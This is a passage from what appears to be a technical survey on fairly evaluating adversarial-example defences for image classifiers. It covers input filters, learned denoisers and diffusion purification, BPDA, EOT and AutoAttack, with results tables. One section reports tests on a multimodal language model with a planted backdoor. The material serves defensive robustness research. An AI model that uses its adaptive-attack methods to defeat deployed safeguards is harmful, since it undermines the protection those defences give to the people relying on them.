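This approximation stays close to the rounded value, but its derivative, $3(c-[c])^2$, is generally not zero. With a quantization step of 16, a coefficient of 18 becomes 1.125 before rounding, where the derivative is 0.05, and a coefficient of 23 becomes 1.44, where the derivative is 0.57. The attack therefore concentrates on coefficients near a rounding threshold, where a small change has the most effect. The identity would give both coefficients the same derivative.

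Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compared these methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression. They also tried BPDA with a trained substitute, an image-to-image network that had learned to imitate the compression. These are the accuracies after ten steps of PGD, in per cent:

| Attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.30 | 70.30 |
| Static, on the undefended network | 65.68 | 60.76 |
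| BPDA with the identity | 18.70 | 10.01 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 8.72 | 5.19 |
| BPDA with a trained substitute | 5.19 | 0.24 |

The static attack at 4/255 lowers accuracy with JPEG by less than five points, and the weakest BPDA attack lowers it by more than fifty. Ten attack steps are also too few, since 400 steps with the differentiable JPEG reduced accuracy to 0.26% on a subset of 5,000 images.

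### Smoothing and bit depth change places

He et al. made the first direct adaptive test of feature squeezing. They drew 100 random test images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, kept those the classifier labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest $L_2$ change to each that produced any wrong label after the filter. The attack succeeded on every image in every setting except 2-bit colour on MNIST, where it succeeded on 99%. Because the success rates are nearly identical, the average distance the attack needed is the more useful measure, and a larger distance means a stronger defence.

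| Defence | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 1.38 |
| Median, 2×2 | 0.205 | 1.57 |
| Median, 3×3 | – | 1.29 |
| Median, 5×5 | – | 0.612 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.945 | 1.43 |
| 1-bit colour | – | 3.86 |
| Combined detector | 0.601 | 4.76 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack needed the equivalent of moving every colour value by about one level out of 255, with or without the 2×2 median filter. With 3-bit colour, it needed about four levels. This reverses the order in Xu and colleagues' static table, where the same median filter averaged 77% and 4-bit colour averaged 45%.

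One qualification to the reversal is that Xu and colleagues' average is for 4 bits, while the adaptive result is for 3. On MNIST, the benefit of bit-depth reduction disappears quickly as bits are added. The average distance falls from 3.86 at 1 bit to 1.69 at 2 bits and 1.39 at 4, which is no better than no defence. A 4-bit filter on CIFAR-10 would probably also be easier to beat than a 3-bit one.

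The other qualification is that the attack on bit depth was weaker than the attack on the median filter. He et al., who published before BPDA existed, ran the optimiser on a network without the rounding step, checked after every step whether the rounded image happened to be misclassified, and restarted from several random points. They acknowledge that this method is not guaranteed to succeed.

The paper's detector experiment suggests that the attack on 3-bit colour missed smaller changes that would have worked. The detector raises an alarm if the classifier's outputs for the original, reduced-colour and smoothed images differ too much. An image that gets past the detector with the wrong label should normally fool the 3-bit filter alone as well. These images were on average only 0.601 from the originals, so the 0.945 reported for 3-bit colour is probably too high. Even 0.6 is almost three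 times the distance for the median filter, so 3-bit colour stays ahead of the median filter in the new order.

A second attack on bit depth used Gumbel-Softmax reparameterisation, which gives every pixel a set of probabilities over the permitted levels and optimises those probabilities. It also succeeded on every MNIST image, but with an average distance of 7.49 at 1 bit and 5.72 at 3 bits, compared with 3.86 and 1.43 for the simpler attack. Testing with only the second attack would have made 3-bit colour seem four times as protective as it was against the simpler one.

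On MNIST, large median filters made the classifier easier to attack. The average distance with a 5×5 filter was less than half that for the undefended network. The filter probably erases thin pen strokes, which leaves the network, trained on sharp digits, close to a mistake before the attack begins. Filters five pixels long and one pixel wide had a similar but smaller effect, with average distances of about 0.94.

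The detector offered little extra protection. On MNIST, it raised the distance needed for a successful attack by 23% over 1-bit colour alone. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images looked less suspicious than the unaltered originals, with an average detector score of 0.168 compared with 0.225. He et al. found much the same when they combined three detectors by other researchers. The distance rose only from 0.11 for the unprotected network to 0.18, partly because images that fooled one detector often fooled the others.

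### Zero per cent for the ImageNet transformations

Athalye and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' transformations with an Inception-v3 network on ImageNet, against an attacker who knew about the transformations. They first reproduced the original finding that the best transformations keep accuracy above 60% under small static attacks. They then attacked each transformation with the method in the table above, using 1,000 random images, each with a randomly chosen target class. Against the strongest defence, every attack made the network predict the target class, and accuracy fell to 0%.

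The attack used a normalised $L_2$-dissimilarity of 0.01, the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered and one-sixth of the level in their main comparison. The paper gives the equivalent root-mean-square change as 0.005 in its summary table but 0.05 in the text. The larger number is probably a slip, because a dissimilarity of 0.01 works out at 0.005 if the root-mean-square pixel value is about 0.5. Repeating the attack at 0.05 would give the attacker ten times the perturbation budget.

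The test used a standard Inception-v3, so it did not directly cover the ResNet-50 networks that Guo and colleagues had retrained on transformed images. Athalye and colleagues note that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know the exact quilting process.

The same study measured 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, but this figure is not directly comparable with the transformations' 0%. The adversarially trained model classifies CIFAR-10 images and faced untargeted attacks under an $L_\infty$ budget, while the transformations faced targeted $L_2$ attacks on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues warn that defences are difficult to compare across datasets because ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and MNIST a much easier one. The 0% shows that the transformations failed against the attacks on ImageNet, but measuring how far adversarial training is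 ahead requires testing both on the same data.

Räber and colleagues provide most of the numbers needed to compare JPEG with adversarial training. They list two adversarially trained ImageNet networks with 33.20% and 28.04% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255. With JPEG as the defence, accuracy was 8.72% or less under ten steps at the same budget, whether the attacker used a differentiable JPEG or a trained substitute.

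### Five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason

A high robust accuracy can mean that the defence works or that the attack does not. Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to a faulty attack:

- **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. The comparison has to use the same budget for both, unlike Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table.
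- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, and could use the same images. The designers of the on/off threshold encoding reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but 67% against images made on another network, which was a warning that the white-box attack was too weak.
- **An attack with no limit on its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time.** With no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
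- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** The suggested check is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not increase the success rate.** Every image that the attacker could use under the smaller budget is still available under the larger one.

Checking all five on a small number of images takes little compute. The researchers say the list may not cover every case, so a defence that passes may still have obfuscated gradients. They think Mądry and colleagues ran all these tests when evaluating adversarial training.

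### Newer tests of the simple filters

Simple filters still appear in new work and still fail. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a model that takes both images and text. It measured how often an altered image made the model produce a chosen phrase, first when the attacker ignored the filter and then when the attacker accounted for it.

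| Filter | Static attack success (%) | Adaptive attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit colour | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| 5-bit colour | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| 4-bit colour | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.0 | 88.5 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Gaussian blur, width 0.5 | 29.5 | 98.0 |
| Gaussian blur, width 1.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Gaussian blur, width 1.5 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

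Six of the nine settings look perfect in the static column, but none of them stops even a fifth of the attacks in the adaptive column. JPEG does a little better than the others, and heavier compression helps slightly, though a stronger attack on the JPEG step might remove that advantage.

Both columns use the same model and budget, so the difference between them comes from the attacker's knowledge of the filter. The percentages themselves do not measure the robustness of an ordinary image classifier, because the researchers had planted a hidden weakness in the model beforehand and used a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

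### Learned compression

Some learned compression methods have held up better. A learned compressor uses one network to reduce an image to a compact code and another to rebuild the image. Its training balances the size of the code, distortion (the difference between the rebuilt image and the original) and realism (how closely the rebuilt images as a group resemble natural ones). If the code has lost the texture of a tree's leaves, a compressor with high realism fills in a plausible texture.

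Räber and colleagues placed several compressors in front of the same ResNet-50. HiFiC is a version of Hyperprior trained for realism, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. The table gives accuracy in per cent under a ten-step attack at 4/255.

| Compressor | Clean | Static | True gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
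| HiFiC | 61.53 | 59.52 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 58.79 | 16.43 | 40.00 | 17.98 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

The results for Hyperprior show why one adaptive attack is not enough. The attack using the true gradient did no damage, although the static attack on the undefended network lowered accuracy by 30 points. Hyperprior's accuracy also barely changed as the budget grew from 2/255 to 16/255, even with 400 steps. Both results are among the five warning signs. The researchers then replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random noise and got almost the same accuracy, so the true gradient was useless to the attacker. They attribute Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking, and the attack using the trained substitute confirmed this by reducing accuracy to under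 1%.

They do not attribute the benefit of realism to masked gradients. Attacks on CRDR worked better with the true gradient than with either form of BPDA, the opposite of the result for Hyperprior. They also measured how much the loss varied around attacked images, since a jagged loss surface can trap a gradient attack. The standard deviation was 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism, so realism had not made the surface rougher.

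That supports the researchers' claim about realism better than it supports CRDR as a whole. Without any compressor, the standard deviation was 0.054, so both versions of CRDR make the surface about six times as uneven. The researchers accept that both versions may mask gradients to some degree. If so, a better attack could lower both scores.

The number of attack steps makes a large difference. With high realism, CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. The low-realism version fell to 7.68%. Part of this gap comes from clean accuracy, which is 16 points higher with high realism, but the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (31%, compared with 17%).

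After ten attack steps, CRDR appears slightly better than the two adversarially trained networks that Räber and colleagues list beside it. After 400 steps, its accuracy is well below the 26% to 35% that RobustBench gives for adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks at the same budget. When the researchers put CRDR in front of eleven leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, accuracy fell in every case. Realistic compression is harder to attack than JPEG or bit-depth reduction, but there is no sign yet that it competes with adversarial training.

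### How toolboxes handle the gradient

Whether an attack is adaptive can depend on a default setting in a software library. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox applies BPDA with the identity to its preprocessing defences unless the user supplies an alternative. An attack on a classifier with bit-depth reduction or JPEG attached therefore takes the defence into account automatically, but attacking the bare classifier and filtering the saved images afterwards is a static test. The option *apply_predict* must also stay on, as it is by default for these two defences, or the toolbox leaves the filter out at test time.

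The identity is a reasonable default but often not the strongest choice. In Räber and colleagues' tests, JPEG kept 18.70% accuracy when the attack used the identity and 5.19% when it used a trained substitute. High-realism CRDR kept 56.36% with the identity and 35.88% with the true gradient. The toolbox lets the programmer replace the identity by overriding *estimate_gradient*, which is worth doing for any defence that scores well under the default. The identity also does not account for randomness, so total-variation minimisation still needs EOT.

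The advertorch library leaves more to the user. *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes a wrapper that takes a defence and a substitute function, runs the defence on the forward pass and uses the substitute's gradient on the backward pass. Without the wrapper, the gradient through a non-differentiable defence is either unavailable or uninformative. An unavailable gradient usually stops the program with an error, so the user notices. An uninformative gradient is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. For example, advertorch runs on PyTorch, whose rounding function returns a gradient of zero without any warning, and PGD then tests the defence against little more than its random starting noise.

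Tutorials can also lead users to a static test. advertorch's *Attack, Defense, and BPDA* chains JPEG compression at quality 10, 5-bit colour and a 3×3 median filter, then first tests this defence on images from an earlier attack on the undefended model. Someone who copied only that part would have a defence comparison that runs but includes no adaptive attack. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* shows how to combine PGD with EOT, but its example defence changes the network's activation function rather than the image.

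Before running the full attack suite, the user can avoid most of these problems by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image, through the whole defended system, for a few images. If every entry is zero, the attack cannot work. Otherwise, the defended system's loss should rise as PGD takes more steps, and the user should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling.

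## Including learned denoisers in the comparison

A learned denoiser processes an image before the classifier does, like a median filter or a JPEG step. Its behaviour comes from training, so its settings include its training data and any attacks used in training. Some denoisers clean an image in one pass through a network, while others need a hundred or more and add fresh random noise along the way. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to compute it through every pass, and many published scores for denoisers are too high because the evaluators could not do this.

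### The guided denoiser

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) starts with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image through several layers and enlarges it again, with side connections that carry fine detail across. The U-Net predicts the attacker's perturbation, which the defence subtracts from the image. The obvious way to train it is to minimise the pixel distance between the cleaned image $\hat x$ and the original $x$.

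At a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, the U-Net reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the accuracy of the Inception-v3 classifier fell slightly, from 14.4% without a denoiser to 13.8% with it. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer in the classifier, and near the output it was almost as large as it was without the denoiser.

The guided denoiser keeps the U-Net but compares the images inside the classifier. If $f_l$ is the classifier's output at layer $l$, the training loss is

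$$L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1 .$$

Training goes as follows:

1. Take 30,000 ImageNet images and make 210,000 attacked versions of them, using FGSM and its iterative form against three networks, at budgets from 1 to 16.
2. Clean each attacked image, then pass the cleaned image and the original through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Adjust the denoiser to bring the two outputs closer together.

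The main version compares logits. It lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, to 76.2%. Under attack, accuracy was 75.2% at a budget of 4 and 69.2% at 16. The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes part of the perturbation and adds other changes that help the classifier.

They called these attacks white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call them oblivious, another word for static. The test attacks also used the same two methods and range of budgets as the training attacks. A version of the denoiser won the NIPS 2017 competition, where no attacker could tailor images to it either.

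Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, accuracy fell from the reported 75.2% to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because this denoiser is differentiable and deterministic. The attack only has to differentiate through one more network, so there is little excuse for leaving this attack out of a comparison.

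### Removing most of the perturbation

The U-Net's failure raises the question of how much of a perturbation a denoiser has to remove. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested this by assuming that the defender knows the perturbation exactly. They attacked a ResNet-152 on 10,000 ImageNet images, then deleted a random part of each perturbation without changing the underlying picture. Against FGSM at a budget of 8, deleting half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy. Deleting 80% raised accuracy from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.

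Removing 80% of the perturbation leaves an average change of 1.6 levels per colour value. Full FGSM attacks with budgets of 1 and 2 reduced the same undefended network's accuracy to 16.4% and 11%. The network is so fragile that 17% accuracy is close to what one would expect with a fifth of the perturbation remaining.

Niu and colleagues also split PGD perturbations into one coarse and three fine frequency bands. At a budget of 8, accuracy was 2% when they deleted only the coarse band and 0% when they deleted any single fine band. It reached 70% when they deleted the coarse band and two fine bands. A denoiser that removes only fine-grained noise therefore leaves enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier.

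These figures are not an upper limit for trained denoisers, which do not delete values at random. The guided denoiser restored most labels under static attack while increasing the pixel noise. Both results mean that similarity between the cleaned image and the original is a poor substitute for robust accuracy, so a comparison should not rank denoisers by it.

### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a generative model, which learns how probable different images are. Their model, a PixelCNN trained on clean images, assigned low probabilities to attacked ones. PixelDefend looks for a more probable image close to the input:

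1. Start with the first colour value in the top-left corner.
2. Consider every value within 16 levels of the input.
3. Choose the most probable one, given the values already chosen, and move on to the next.

The setting of 16 levels is for CIFAR-10 and was chosen to exceed the largest change an attacker is likely to make. Finding the most probable image in the permitted range would take too much computation, so the method chooses each value in turn without revising earlier ones.

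With an ordinary ResNet, PixelDefend lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and scored 46% against the strongest attack at a budget of 8. With an FGSM-trained ResNet, it scored about 70%. A network trained on BIM examples scored 32% in the same table, so PixelDefend appeared far ahead of adversarial training. But the attacks used only the classifier's gradient.

Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system with BIM. The gradient vanished over the long computation, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It also took about ten hours per 100 images. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find.

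Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the long gradient, and reduced the accuracy of a classifier from 95% on clean images to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network did not make it more robust. Their defence was not identical to the original because they used a newer version of PixelCNN, for which a trained copy was available. That difference is unlikely to explain a drop of 37 points. As for the ten hours, they argue that making an attack slower does not make a defence more robust.

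The same study attacked Defense-GAN, which searches a generator network's possible outputs for the image closest to the input and uses that image instead. The study found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The actual search is imperfect, and this disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images. Much of the remaining robustness may therefore come from errors in the search.

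### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Shrink the image values slightly and add random noise: $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$. Here $x'$ is the attacked image, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls as the chosen noise level $t^*$ rises.
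2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, with a little fresh noise at each step.
3. Classify the result.

For $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, "Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" sets $t^*$ to 0.1, or about 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. Under the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels on the 0–255 scale, about five times the attacker's limit of 8. A larger $t^*$ adds more noise, which hides more of both the perturbation and the picture.

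Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Their second theorem bounds the distance between the cleaned image and the original by the size of the attacker's perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it does not guarantee that cleaning brings the image closer to the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that purification rarely restores the original and more often suppresses or redirects the perturbation.

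DiffPure's first reported robust accuracy was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 89.02% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy was more than five points above that of the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no additional data. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack with EOT and tried seriously to give it the defence's full gradient. Robust accuracy still fell by 24 points when other researchers computed the gradient differently and changed the attack.

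### Memory and the gradient

To compute a gradient in the ordinary way, the software stores the intermediate results of every step, so the memory it needs grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. Evaluators have several ways around this limit:

- BPDA with the identity ignores the denoiser on the backward pass.
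- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. It needs the same memory however long the chain is, but numerical errors can make the gradient wrong.
- A surrogate chain removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. The attacker computes the gradient through this short chain and tests the images on the real defence.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest. It gives the full gradient but takes longer.

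These are DiffPure's scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. The 70.64% score comes from Nie and colleagues, and the others come from Lee and Kim.

| Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | PGD with EOT | 81.45 |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38 |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack with EOT | 70.64 |
| Surrogate chain | AutoAttack | 63.60 |
| Surrogate chain | PGD with EOT | 46.84 |

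The choice of gradient and attack changes the score by up to 35 points. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing to obtain full gradients, with many EOT samples and attack steps, and measured 45.83% for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps. This is close to the surrogate result, so the shortened chain seems to have inflated the defence's score very little here. Lee and Kim found that lengthening the surrogate usually made the attack slightly stronger, but could weaken it at a higher noise level. An evaluator should therefore try several surrogate lengths and report the lowest accuracy.

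BPDA with the identity overestimates robustness the most. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that diffusion models, unlike JPEG and blurring, make large, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity is a poor substitute for them. Anyone who tests a diffusion model with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's default gradient may therefore get a score near 81% without noticing that it is too high.

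A weak gradient can also hide differences between denoisers. GDMP is a diffusion defence that steers the cleaned image back towards the input. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity and without any steering:

| Steering | Clean (%) | BPDA (%) | Surrogate chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

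Structural similarity adds six points of clean accuracy, but the stronger attack shows that it removes most of the robustness, presumably because steering towards the input also steers towards the attacker's perturbation. Under BPDA, robustness barely falls, so structural similarity looks like the best choice.

The adjoint method can make a harmful defence look useful. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, which adds a differential equation to the classifier instead of cleaning the image. The classifier scored 53.69% without SODEF. With it, the classifier scored 57.76% under an attack using the adjoint method, but only 49.28% under an attack using the full gradient.

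Some evaluators run only black-box attacks, which need no gradients, or leave the table cell for the adaptive attack empty. An average over the remaining columns then favours the denoiser because it omits the attack most likely to succeed.

Even with the memory problem solved, the attack requires a lot of computation. Lee and Kim ran 200 attack steps with 20 random draws at each. With a five-step surrogate, that means 20,000 denoising steps per image, and a full chain of 100 steps would require 400,000. They therefore tested only 512 images, as did Nie and colleagues. With that many images, an accuracy of 47% has a sampling error of about four points either way. The much smaller ± figures in these papers describe variation between runs on the same images.

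The *ADBM* results suggest that diffusion purification can be included with less computation by using DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model that can remove the noise in fewer steps. Cutting the denoising steps from 100 to one changed robust accuracy from 41.21% to 41.41% and lowered clean accuracy only from 93.50% to 91.80%. A one-step version needs little memory, so an evaluator can attack it with exact gradients. This version should have its own row because it is a different defence from the original DiffPure.

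### How much of the robustness is randomness

DiffPure draws fresh noise for every image, both before and during denoising. Nie and colleagues compared this process with an equivalent one that adds no noise during denoising. Under attack, the random version was 70.64% accurate and the other 39.86%, although their accuracies on clean images were within two points of each other.

Part of that gap came from the attack. Lee and Kim compared DDPM, which adds noise at each denoising step, with DDIM, under PGD with EOT. At the noise level of DiffPure's CIFAR-10 test, DDPM's accuracy was less than eight points higher (44.77% to 37.15%). With twice as many noising steps, the two were about equal.

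*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attacks with the randomness fixed. It concluded that diffusion-based defences mainly use randomness to evade the most effective attack directions, and that they cannot remove adversarial perturbations. Robustness from randomness still counts if the attacker cannot predict the random draws, but a comparison must then report how many draws the attack used and check that using more draws does not lower the score.

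The length of the noising process has a similar double effect. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a moderate length gave the best robust accuracy. It attributed the weakness of short processes to gradients that are easier for an attacker to compute. Some of the benefit of a longer process may therefore disappear as attacks improve.

### The case for denoisers

The strongest practical argument for a denoiser is that it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained without reference to the classifier or to any attack. In static tests, a version of the guided denoiser trained with Inception-v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained with the ResNet itself. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lacks this advantage because it retrains the classifier on denoised images, so it should be grouped with other defences that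 retrain.

The second argument is that a denoiser doesn't have to be designed for one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against $L_\infty$ attacks, $L_2$ attacks, and attacks that bend the image slightly instead of changing its colours. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. A network adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

These scores came from the adjoint method, and the $L_\infty$ figure is probably much too high. Nie and colleagues also used different noise levels for different tests. Their main CIFAR-10 tables use 0.1 for $L_\infty$ and 0.075 for $L_2$, while this table uses 0.125. A defender who does not know the attack in advance has to choose one noise level, so a fair comparison should use the same value in every column.

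Under Lee and Kim's stronger attacks, how DiffPure compares with adversarial training depends on the test. On CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$ 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 46.84%, well below the 63% of a comparable adversarially trained network. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, it keeps 79.45%, about the same as such networks under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scores 38.71%, level with a good adversarially trained ResNet-50, and has higher clean accuracy. But the ImageNet test used only 20 attack steps, and a longer attack might show a gap between them.

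Lee and Kim also proposed a better version of DiffPure, which repeats the cleaning eight times with gradually more noise. It scored 55.82% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine points above DiffPure but still behind adversarial training. It uses 470 denoising steps per run and averages ten runs, so classifying one image takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion model. Nie and colleagues accept that even the original DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

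Combining a denoiser with adversarial training can leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained network more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. Under their surrogate attack, putting a diffusion model in front of one adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. A TRADES network fell from 55.32% to 54.02%, and adding more noise lowered both accuracies further.

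The newest attacks also weaken the claim that denoisers work against any kind of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues' DiffBreak (2025) makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them with a measure of visual similarity instead of an $L_p$ norm. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result should not be listed in an 8/255 column and does not show how an adversarially trained network would do under the same attack. *TARO* reports much better results for its own diffusion defence, including against images made to fool DiffPure, but these are the first results for a new defence.

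## Choosing a common attack suite and budget

The same attack code can be far stronger against one defence than another, so running it on every defence doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested about 50 published networks with several attacks. One version of PGD left a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% accuracy, and another version with a different loss reduced it to 0%. The same two attacks left Mądry and colleagues' model with 44.75% and 44.28%. A comparison that used only the first attack would have put Pang and colleagues' network 45 points ahead, but under the second attack it is 44 points behind.

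An evaluator can design a separate attack for each defence instead, but then the scores depend on the evaluator's skill and effort. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence published at a leading security conference. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line of the code reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

### Standard suites and tailored attacks

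Croce and Hein favour a standard suite with no settings for the evaluator to tune, because they found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get their evaluation wrong. Their suite, AutoAttack, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and lower by more than 10 points for 13 of them. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

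RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used standardised robustness benchmark, scores its entries with AutoAttack and excludes defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but they consider reliable scores more important than including every defence.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues for attacks tailored to each defence. Researchers developed and tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so these attacks may well work badly on a new one. An evaluator should therefore ask why the defence might stop a standard attack and change the attack accordingly. The paper considers non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use in testing.

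*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* goes further and argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. It covers thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The paper's new attacks used only known techniques and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. A common mistake in the earlier tests was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken another defence without changing it to suit the new one. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the 2019 guidelines, so the two works come from much the same group of researchers.

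The choice matters more for some defences than for others. An adversarially trained network has no extra component for the attacker to adapt to. For the top three entries on an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, a further attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 points from AutoAttack's figure. A network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes its gradient useless. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues reduced this to 7.40% just by restarting one of AutoAttack's components 30 times.

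### A fixed core and one adaptive attack each

The usual compromise is to run a fixed core of attacks on every defence, plus at least one adaptive attack designed for that defence. RobustBench similarly lists each network's AutoAttack score and, in a separate column, the lowest robust accuracy any evaluation has found.

When a comparison includes input transformations and denoisers, the core attacks have to run on the whole defended system, using BPDA for steps without useful gradients and EOT for random ones. Otherwise, they are a white-box test of adversarial training but only a static test of the other defences, because they don't take the transformation or denoiser into account. The adversarially trained network should also get an additional attack, such as a longer run with more target classes, even though this will probably change its result little.

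This arrangement still leaves room for unequal effort. Several measures reduce it:

- Set the same limit on attack steps for every defence, and record the computing time as well, because one step through a diffusion model may cost a hundred times as much as one through a median filter.
- Try each tailored attack on every other defence to which it can apply.
- Publish the code and the trained models, so that others can look for a stronger attack.

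*AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks using the same maximum number of forward and backward passes for each, because papers that propose new attacks often allow them a different number from the attacks they are compared with.

Re-implementing the defences may take longer than attacking them. Carlini and colleagues mention in their guidelines that, in the 2018 study of nine ICLR defences, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

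### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss often stops rising after a few steps. APGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since that check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving it continues from the best point found so far, so the search becomes more local.

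The second is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Cross-entropy fails when the network is very confident, because its gradient then rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single label. Let $c$ be the logit of the correct class, $w$ the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ the highest and third-highest logits overall. The loss is

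$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

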